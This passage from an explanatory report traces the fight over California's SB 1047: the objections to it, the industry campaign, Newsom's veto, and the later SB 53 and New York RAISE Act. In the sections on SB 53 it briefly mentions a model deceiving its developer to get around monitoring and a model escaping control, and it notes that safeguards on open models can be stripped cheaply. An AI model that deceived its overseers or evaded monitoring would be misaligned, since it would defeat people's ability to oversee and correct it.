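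But developers who publish a model's weights have to do more to meet the standard of reasonable care, because they have to consider what strangers will do to the model. Brookings noted that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly committee, which saw the same difficulty, cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, at most about 200,000 tokens, could start to change a model's behavior. Yet the bill would hold the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computation. The committee doubted that this was possible and left the problem to later changes in the threshold.

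SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether as open weights or as a paid service. If safeguards were the only thing keeping a model from helping to build a weapon, its developer probably could not have lawfully published the weights. Open-source developers were therefore right that the bill restricted open models, and Lessig went too far in writing that nothing in it would restrict access to them. Supporters could still reasonably defend the restriction, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

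How restrictive the bill would have been depends on how many models could have caused critical harm. In the summer of 2024, no open model was large enough for the bill to cover, and few people thought existing ones could cause such harm. The bill would have had little immediate effect on open-source developers, who were objecting to what might happen when open models reached the threshold.

### The "kill switch"

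Li and Lofgren also objected to the shutdown requirement. Li thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could switch off, and Lofgren made the same argument about entrepreneurs. Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren that the bill clearly limited the requirement to models in the developer's possession.

The bill was less clear than that when he wrote. The June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to "derivatives" that the developer controlled, but they also required the ability to shut down "a covered model", without that limit. A careful reader could have taken this to include published weights. The final amendments applied the limit there too, and after that the objection had no basis in the text. But in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Mark Lemley, a law professor there, still said the bill burdened open-source developers because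 they could not ensure an off switch would work.

### Regulating models or their uses

Opponents also argued, as Mistral and the French government had in 2023, that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Ng wanted rules against deepfake pornography, standard ways of marking AI-generated content, and more money for safety research. The main reason for a veto in the letter NetChoice published was that the bill regulated models rather than misuse.

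Rules on how AI is used work well where a business uses it openly and a regulator can inspect it, as in hiring or lending, but they are poorly suited to the harms SB 1047 covered. Someone who wants to release a pathogen is already prepared to commit murder, so a rule about permitted uses will not deter them. If a model causes damage on its own, there is no user to regulate. In both cases, only the developer can test for the danger in advance.

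Lofgren and Eshoo answered this better than most other opponents by proposing federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, since a model can only supply instructions. Such controls would be useful with or without SB 1047, but they would not help against cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Critics also complained that the bill ignored harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the legislature takes up one problem per bill, and that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through it that August, several of them on those subjects. Lessig compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods.

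### Thresholds that age

Li called the threshold arbitrary. Li misstated it as a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, when the bill required both, but the objection does not depend on that error. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all support open-source AI, told Wiener that the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In a letter published by CCIA (2024), a coalition of trade groups argued that a rule based on size instead of ability would cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

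The Assembly committee largely agreed, observing in its analysis that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, while one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The bill therefore required an agency to update the computing thresholds.

The $100 million condition was harder to keep current. Wiener added it in the spring of 2024 to show that he was "not looking to cover startups", as he put it in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. But computing power tends to get cheaper. If the price halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, however dangerous it was, and only the legislature could bring it back under the law. Over time, the bill was therefore more likely to miss dangerous models than to start covering small companies, the opposite of what most of its critics feared.

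Neither side described the effect on startups quite accurately. Brookings reports that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of the training cost. When the firm wrote on August 2, the bill had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, but it already required 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $30 million at the price assumed above. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill did not apply to startups, but it had no exemption based on a company's size or age. A California startup with as much money as Mistral raised in December 2023 could have trained a covered model.

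Li similarly accepted that academic models were below the threshold but feared that more government investment in public research would push them above it. That could have happened, but a university able to spend $100 million on training a single model could presumably also afford an audit.

### Immature tests and vague standards

Lofgren mainly objected that nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. She wrote that the bill required companies to adhere to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet produced. Under the bill's text, developers only had to "consider" such guidance. Gandhi wrote that NIST had released its guidance in July 2024, but Wiener described that document as a draft in his own letter.

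Neither correction solved the underlying problem. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they find none, they may not have looked in the right way. Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for settled standards will never act, and that the largest companies had already promised, to the White House and at the Seoul summit, to run such tests. Those promises carried no fines, so a company could sensibly make them and still resist a law with the same content. The bill also required more than the companies had promised, including outside audits and signed statements to the attorney general.

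Under the bill's standard of reasonable care, a court would have compared a developer with others working on similar models. A company that ran the best tests available would have had a good defense even if those tests missed something. But the standard also limited what the bill could achieve, because if the whole industry tested badly, bad tests might have counted as reasonable.

Ng worried that a jury that knew about a disaster might, years later, condemn precautions that had seemed sensible at the time. The trade groups asked in their letter whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out critical harm by a third party. Under the bill's text it could, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. In an open letter, researchers at Caltech had similarly treated the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" as a demand for near-certainty, although,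 as Brookings points out, that version stated that the term did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the change to "reasonable care" probably made the bill less strict and the law more predictable.

Ng's worry about hindsight is harder to dismiss, but it applies to every product under negligence law. Wiener told Lawfare that people could already sue AI developers if their models did harm. He was right, so vetoing the bill would not remove the uncertainty. Some of the bill's terms were still vague, including "materially enabled" and the clause on other harms of comparable severity. The trade groups complained that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but this was a poor example, because a campaign would have qualified only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the order of $500 million.

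Before August, the bill required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, promoted the claim that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Of the objections, this one departed furthest from the bill's text. Perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. Ng described the risk more carefully, writing that developers might find it hard to know what they were swearing to. Wiener then dropped the perjury penalty.

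### State or federal law

OpenAI told Wiener that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Lofgren and Eshoo agreed, although they had defended Californian privacy and clean air laws against Congress. They argued that AI affects national security and competition with China, and that a state cannot control software that crosses its borders. If California blocked the publication of a dangerous model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it.

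Wiener replied that companies could not escape the bill by moving, because it would apply to any developer that did business in California. The bill did not say this, so he was relying on the general reach of state law. The leading American laboratories all did business in the state, and few would have given up what Wiener called the world's fifth-largest economy. A foreign developer with no Californian customers could have ignored the bill, as Lofgren and Eshoo implied.

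Both sides said they would prefer a good federal law, but they disagreed about whether Congress would pass one. Wiener noted that, apart from its law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks. SB 1047 would not have blocked a federal law, because it did not apply where federal law preempted it.

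## The campaign against SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and it had opponents almost immediately. Through the spring, they were mostly trade associations writing to committees. Politico's first analysis of the bill mentioned one, the Chamber of Progress. By early April, the California Chamber of Commerce was calling the requirements confusing and infeasible (CalChamber, 2024). SIIA (2024), a software industry association, published a joint letter of May 8 in which several trade associations told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the issue belonged at the federal level.

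The letters had little visible effect. On May 21 the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in its June analysis. The other seven senators did not vote. Companies probably saw little reason to do more at that stage, because the bill still needed the Assembly's approval and the governor's signature, and it covered only models that nobody had yet trained.

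### Investors join the fight

After the Senate vote, the bill had a real chance of becoming law, and venture capital firms began to campaign against it. In a June podcast, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would set a precedent for other states and have a "huge butterfly effect" on innovation, as Pluribus News reported in *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. In July, Y Combinator hosted an event where startup founders grilled Wiener. Andrew Ng made a surprise appearance there to attack the bill, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

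Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the investors had activated a network of AI companies. Klein thought the resulting campaign was out of proportion to public feeling. He was not neutral, but his explanation is plausible. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an August 2 letter to Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, so it could alert the founders of all those firms, who had some reason to listen.

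The firm was answering a July 1 letter in which Wiener had called its public warnings to startups misleading. It denied fearmongering, argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, and warned that legal challenges would tie the bill up in court. It also noted that Apple and Meta had recently decided to withhold some AI models from the European Union, and suggested that developers might treat California the same way.

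By then, tech workers were also attacking the bill on social media. This opposition was not yet visible in the legislature, where Assembly committees approved the bill 8 to 0 on June 18 and 9 to 1 on July 2.

### August: companies, professors and Congress

Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill but wrote little about its protections for whistleblowers, as Local News Matters noted in *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would hurt innovation in California and that the federal government should make the rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which was organized by the Center for AI Safety, a backer of SB 1047.

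Open-source groups had a separate complaint. Mozilla president Mark Surman told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out anyone building on open models, from Meta down to universities and nonprofits, though he said Mozilla favored regulating AI (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*). Researchers at the University of California and Caltech, who had no company to protect, also wrote open letters against the bill. Some other academic critics had commercial interests. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Fei-Fei Li had co-founded a startup that had raised $230 million, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its investors.

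By the end of the month, more than 150 organizations and individuals had publicly opposed the bill, including San Francisco Mayor London Breed. Pluribus News cites a tally in a Senate analysis in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Such a tally counts a trade association and a lone founder equally and leaves out everyone who never contacted the legislature, so it is a better measure of how well each side organized than of public opinion.

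The most damaging opponents were Democrats. On August 15, the day Wiener announced his largest concessions, eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Zoe Lofgren led the group, and Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed. They warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, did not sign, but she soon issued her own statement, which called the bill ill informed and cited Li as an authority.

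Members of Congress seldom campaign so openly against a bill from their own party's state legislators. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary in favor of the bill, points out that Google was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Pelosi may have had a local motive, because Wiener wanted her seat and her daughter was a possible rival for it, but that would not explain why the other eight members opposed the bill. Lofgren had also set out detailed objections to the bill's reliance on unfinished testing standards, which she would hardly have needed if she were acting only for a donor.

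### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, so it lost only two yes votes on balance. Most of the increase in noes corresponds to a fall in the number of senators not voting, from seven to one. The campaign seems to have persuaded some senators to oppose the bill openly while winning over very few of its supporters.

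Representative Lofgren wrote to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, whose district overlaps with hers. Before a key vote, she also personally urged other lawmakers to reject the bill. Rivas still voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

Opponents were losing in the legislature and had already turned to the governor, as SoRelle would expect. On the day of the Assembly vote, eight organizations asked Newsom for a veto in a letter that the Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The signatories included NetChoice, the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and free-market policy groups such as the R Street Institute. They had a recent precedent in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont had effectively killed an AI bill that year by threatening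 to veto it.

### The supporters

In California, an outside organization that proposes a bill or campaigns for it can be its official sponsor. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favored the bill, describes the bill's origins based on anonymous sources among its supporters. Wiener took an interest after attending discussions about AI in San Francisco in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, founded by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, probably supplied technical expertise. Encode Justice was a youth movement started by teenagers. Economic Security California's parent organization, a progressive nonprofit, contributed the plan for a public computing cluster that academics could use.

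These groups had wealthy backers too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given the Center for AI Safety several million dollars. Those grants went to the research center, while its separate lobbying arm sponsored the bill. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, had helped found the Economic Security Project, the national organization behind Economic Security California. Critics accused Hendrycks of having a financial interest in regulation, and he responded by giving away about $20 million in shares of an AI company.

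Hinton and Bengio gave the bill its scientific credibility, and more than 70 academics eventually backed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, endorsed it on X, though he had once called Wiener an "utter scumbag". His support weakened the claim that only opponents of technology wanted the bill. It may have done less to persuade Newsom, who had fallen out with Musk over politics and a doctored video of Kamala Harris.

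Anthropic took a more guarded position. After requesting substantial changes and obtaining several in August, it wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. Newsom could read the letter as support from a leading developer or as evidence that even a friendly one had doubts. In both readings, the letter weakened the argument that no company could accept the rules. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta weakened the charge that large companies had designed the bill to keep out competitors.

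On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. Many of them were contradicting the position of their current or former employers. Soon afterwards, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainers made the same request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The signatories included Pedro Pascal, Alec Baldwin and the producer Shonda Rhimes.

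Labor unions also supported the bill. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the service employees' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' and ironworkers' unions, and the state labor federation as supporters. It also lists the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and a few AI startups.

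Some of these allies did not share the sponsors' fears. SAG-AFTRA had a separate dispute with AI companies over copies of actors' voices and faces. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought that many of the actors simply disliked AI and knew little about catastrophic risk.

### Lobbyists and money

The cost of the campaign cannot be determined because California's disclosure rules require companies to report their total lobbying expenses and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters from January to June 2024.

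Google then reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September, more than any other lobbying employer in the state. It gave $9.75 million of that to two groups that advertised against bills requiring platforms to pay for news, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). That left under $1 million for all its other lobbying, including any against SB 1047, and its disclosure named more than 30 bills. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter and Amazon more than $918,000, also on many subjects.

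Wiener played down the lobbying inside the Capitol, telling LAist that Google's work against his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online and on social media. On September 13, two weeks after the legislature adjourned, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The donations came too late to change any votes, although lawmakers may well have expected such gifts.

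The opponents' choice of lobbyists is more informative than the totals. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whom Transformer describes as a confidant of Newsom. Kinney had worked in the state Senate and the governor's office before co-founding the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019, according to Capitol Weekly. Other opponents also hired prominent firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Such connections would have been less useful to an opponent that expected to defeat the bill in the Assembly.

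### Calls, petitions and signatures

The clearest evidence of individual opposition to the bill is an *Open Letter* to Newsom, which had 228 signatures in mid-September, though at least four people appear twice. Most signatures came from founders, executives, engineers, investors and academics. LeCun signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, and three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its cryptocurrency arm. Seven signatories worked at one startup, Black Forest Labs. Two described themselves as retired, and one "concerned citizen" listed an affiliation with Felicis, a venture capital firm.

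Their messages were often heartfelt, and these people had done more than lend their names to a lobbyist. A health technology founder wrote that his company could not work without open-source AI, and the founder of Nous Research said the company had begun moving its offices out of California. Nearly all of them, however, did work that the bill might affect, directly or through the models they used.

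The bill's sponsors reported larger numbers, with more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. They had organized some of this support themselves. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, thanks readers for writing to Newsom. A few thousand calls also do not amount to a popular movement in a state of about 39 million people.

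The Los Angeles Times, Pluribus News and Roll Call focus on companies, associations, investors, professors and politicians in their coverage of the bill. None of them describes street protests against it or a flood of constituent mail like the one members of Congress received about the seatbelt interlock. Opponents may have made calls that nobody counted or reported.

### Newsom's decision

Newsom had until the end of September to decide. In mid-September he appeared at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where he watched two AI experts argue backstage about the bill. He told the audience that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". In an interview he said it was a rare bill whose outcome depended on who called him last and how persuasive that person was.

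Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill covered models based on the cost and computation of training them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

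Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments in the same message. The Chamber of Progress had called the harms theoretical, but he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. OpenAI and the members of Congress had wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, but he wrote that a California-only rule "may well be warranted". He also called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

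### How well the stated reason holds up

If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to extend the bill to cover them, which Newsom did not propose. Astral Codex Ten observes that nobody in the debate had wanted a veto on the grounds that the bill spared small models. The opponents' letters support this, since Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the thresholds would soon cover many startups.

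Newsom's remark about basic functions describes the bill poorly. The bill placed duties on the developers of covered models, and a shop that used such a model to answer customers' questions would have had none. Newsom may have meant that the state should regulate uses instead of models, as Mistral and Ng had argued. That position is coherent, but regulating uses would do little against deliberate attacks.

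Newsom had a stronger case when he wrote that the science of AI risk was still developing. The federal AI Safety Institute had not finished its guidance on national security risks. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the researchers who had helped shape it. Both could be right, because good researchers had advised on the bill but the tests it relied on were immature.

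Newsom's conduct before and after the veto casts more doubt on his reason than the wording does. Wiener said in his response that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. But when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he said he had offered its authors several amendments. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law on frontier models that also used a computing threshold. Such a threshold therefore cannot have been enough on its own to make him reject a bill, though he may have accepted one more readily in a law with lighter duties.

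### Donors, Congress and California's lead

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to an industry pressure campaign. Astral Codex Ten emphasizes the role of Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. According to the Los Angeles Times, more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to that campaign. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, said that angering such donors would frighten any politician thinking of running for president.

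The donations show that the opponents had access to Newsom and a claim on his goodwill, but not that he would have signed the bill without them. Most of these gifts came years before SB 1047 existed, and Conway had also supported Wiener without persuading him to drop the bill. Public records do not reveal what donors, lobbyists or members of Congress said to Newsom in private, or who made the last call.

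There is better evidence that Newsom wanted to protect California's competitive position, a motive he stated openly. "I want to maintain our dominance," he said at Dreamforce. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and a close friend, that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly damage the state's competitiveness. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, many of them in technology, so a governor could worry about the industry without owing it any favors. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

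Newsom sometimes acted against the industry's wishes. That year he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. In the month before the veto he also signed 17 AI bills, on topics including deepfakes and the labeling of AI-generated content, as the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). But he twice vetoed rules requiring human operators in driverless trucks. He seems to have been willing to regulate particular harms from finished products but reluctant to slow the development of a major new technology. This pattern is equally consistent with his stated preference for rules on use and with economic caution, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

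Opposition from Pelosi and eight other congressional Democrats may have made the veto easier, because Newsom could reject the bill without appearing to side with Republicans or with the industry alone. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but there is no direct evidence that any of them changed his mind. Pelosi praised him on X less than an hour after the veto. Andreessen, Conway, the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, also welcomed it.

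Lawmakers could have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short, and the November deadline passed without an override. The opponents had lost every recorded vote but prevailed through the veto. Hollywood actors and national newspapers were following the decision, so it was not made out of public view in Culpepper's sense, but it let one official with close ties to the industry overrule large majorities of the legislature.

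Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had campaigned hard against the bill, later said that venture capitalists should not lead the debate on regulation. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he told Fortune (2024). Newsom asked a group of experts to help design better rules and named Li as one of its leaders. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action found it ironic to give that task to someone who had opposed the bill. Li answered that it would be just as odd to leave out the academics and startup founders who were building AI. The report Newsom had called for became a basis for the law he signed in 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

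## The state laws that passed in 2025: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener on frontier models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. On December 19, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, after the legislature agreed to rewrite most of it to resemble SB 53. Neither law forbids developers from releasing a dangerous model, which SB 1047 would have done.

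### Newsom's working group

Fei-Fei Li led the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, together with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their final report came out in June 2025. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group wanted developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also favored independent evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers.

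The report helped to answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. It found that evidence of models helping novices toward biological and chemical weapons had grown since its March draft, a passage Wiener quoted in a California State Senate press release. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the recommendations mostly mirrored SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, but lacked any serious discussion of legal liability. The group's recommendations on safety plans and incident reports closely resembled the bill's, but it did not propose a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

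In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the report. The Senate had already voted 37 to 0 for an earlier version, which was mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. When Wiener announced the new text on social media, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the condition that training cost more than $100 million. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).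 The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. It sets no minimum standard for those safeguards. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

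When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

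Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

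SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but only if their job involves managing the risk of such incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the cap for a first violation would have been about $10 million or more.

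### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8. The company said the bill would legally require practices it already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. It preferred this approach to SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also asked for more detailed reporting and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. On September 5, lawmakers had removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

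OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, made the proposal in an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He argued that federal agencies could run tests involving classified knowledge that no state could match, and warned that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors. OpenAI (2025) presented the letter as a response to some 1,000 state bills on AI.

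The argument about testing expertise was reasonable, but the proposal would have let OpenAI avoid much of the disclosure that SB 53 was meant to secure. Transformer pointed out that signatories of the European code do not have to publish their safety frameworks and model cards in full. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills. The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict as California's.

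Meta said less in public. A spokesman told TechCrunch in September that SB 53 was a step toward balanced regulation but could be improved. Lehane's proposal would have helped Meta less because the company had refused to sign the European code. Meta belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. In August, Meta set up a super PAC for California elections.

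The registered opponents listed in the Assembly committee's analysis and in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) are nearly all trade and business associations, and they do not include OpenAI or Meta. According to Transformer, companies complained mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspaper columns, and now objected mainly to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and conflicting state rules.

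### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics while the legislature was still considering the bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had criticized OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and several other nonprofits also received subpoenas.

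Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with such groups. Kwon added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

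Kwon's explanation gives a legitimate reason for asking about Musk's money. It explains the request about SB 53 less well, since that had nothing to do with the restructuring. Whatever the motive, the demands burdened small organizations with few lawyers, and OpenAI could have asked much narrower questions.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The industry later spent money to keep Bores out of Congress. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that lawmakers amend it in the next session, and Governor Kathy Hochul used this custom to reopen negotiations over the whole text.

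Hochul's first offer was nearly a word-for-word copy of SB 53 (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The sponsors accepted California's text as a base and negotiated some of their own provisions back in. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the result with SB 53.

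| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Spent over $100 million on computing power | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue |
| Duties before release | Safety protocol, tests, safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and risk summaries | Safety protocol, safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework "in detail" and risk summaries |
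| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Audits | Outside audit every year | None | Annual review by the developer | None; framework describes use of outside evaluators |
| Liability | State could sue over harm from a breach of duty | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or own framework | Fines; no private lawsuits | Fines; no private lawsuits |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

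The amendments made the RAISE Act's rules on who must comply almost the same as SB 53's. The original bill would have covered a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell once it had spent $100 million on computing power. The amended law does not cover such a laboratory until its revenue passes $500 million. The amendments also adopted California's definition of catastrophe, which is stricter in one respect. The original bill required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. The amended law lowers the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

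New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo, which says the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation could delay a report. New York requires developers to describe their safety measures in detail, while California requires them to describe their "approach". The amendments also created an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charges large developers for its costs. California has no comparable regulator for frontier models.

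### What the opposition removed

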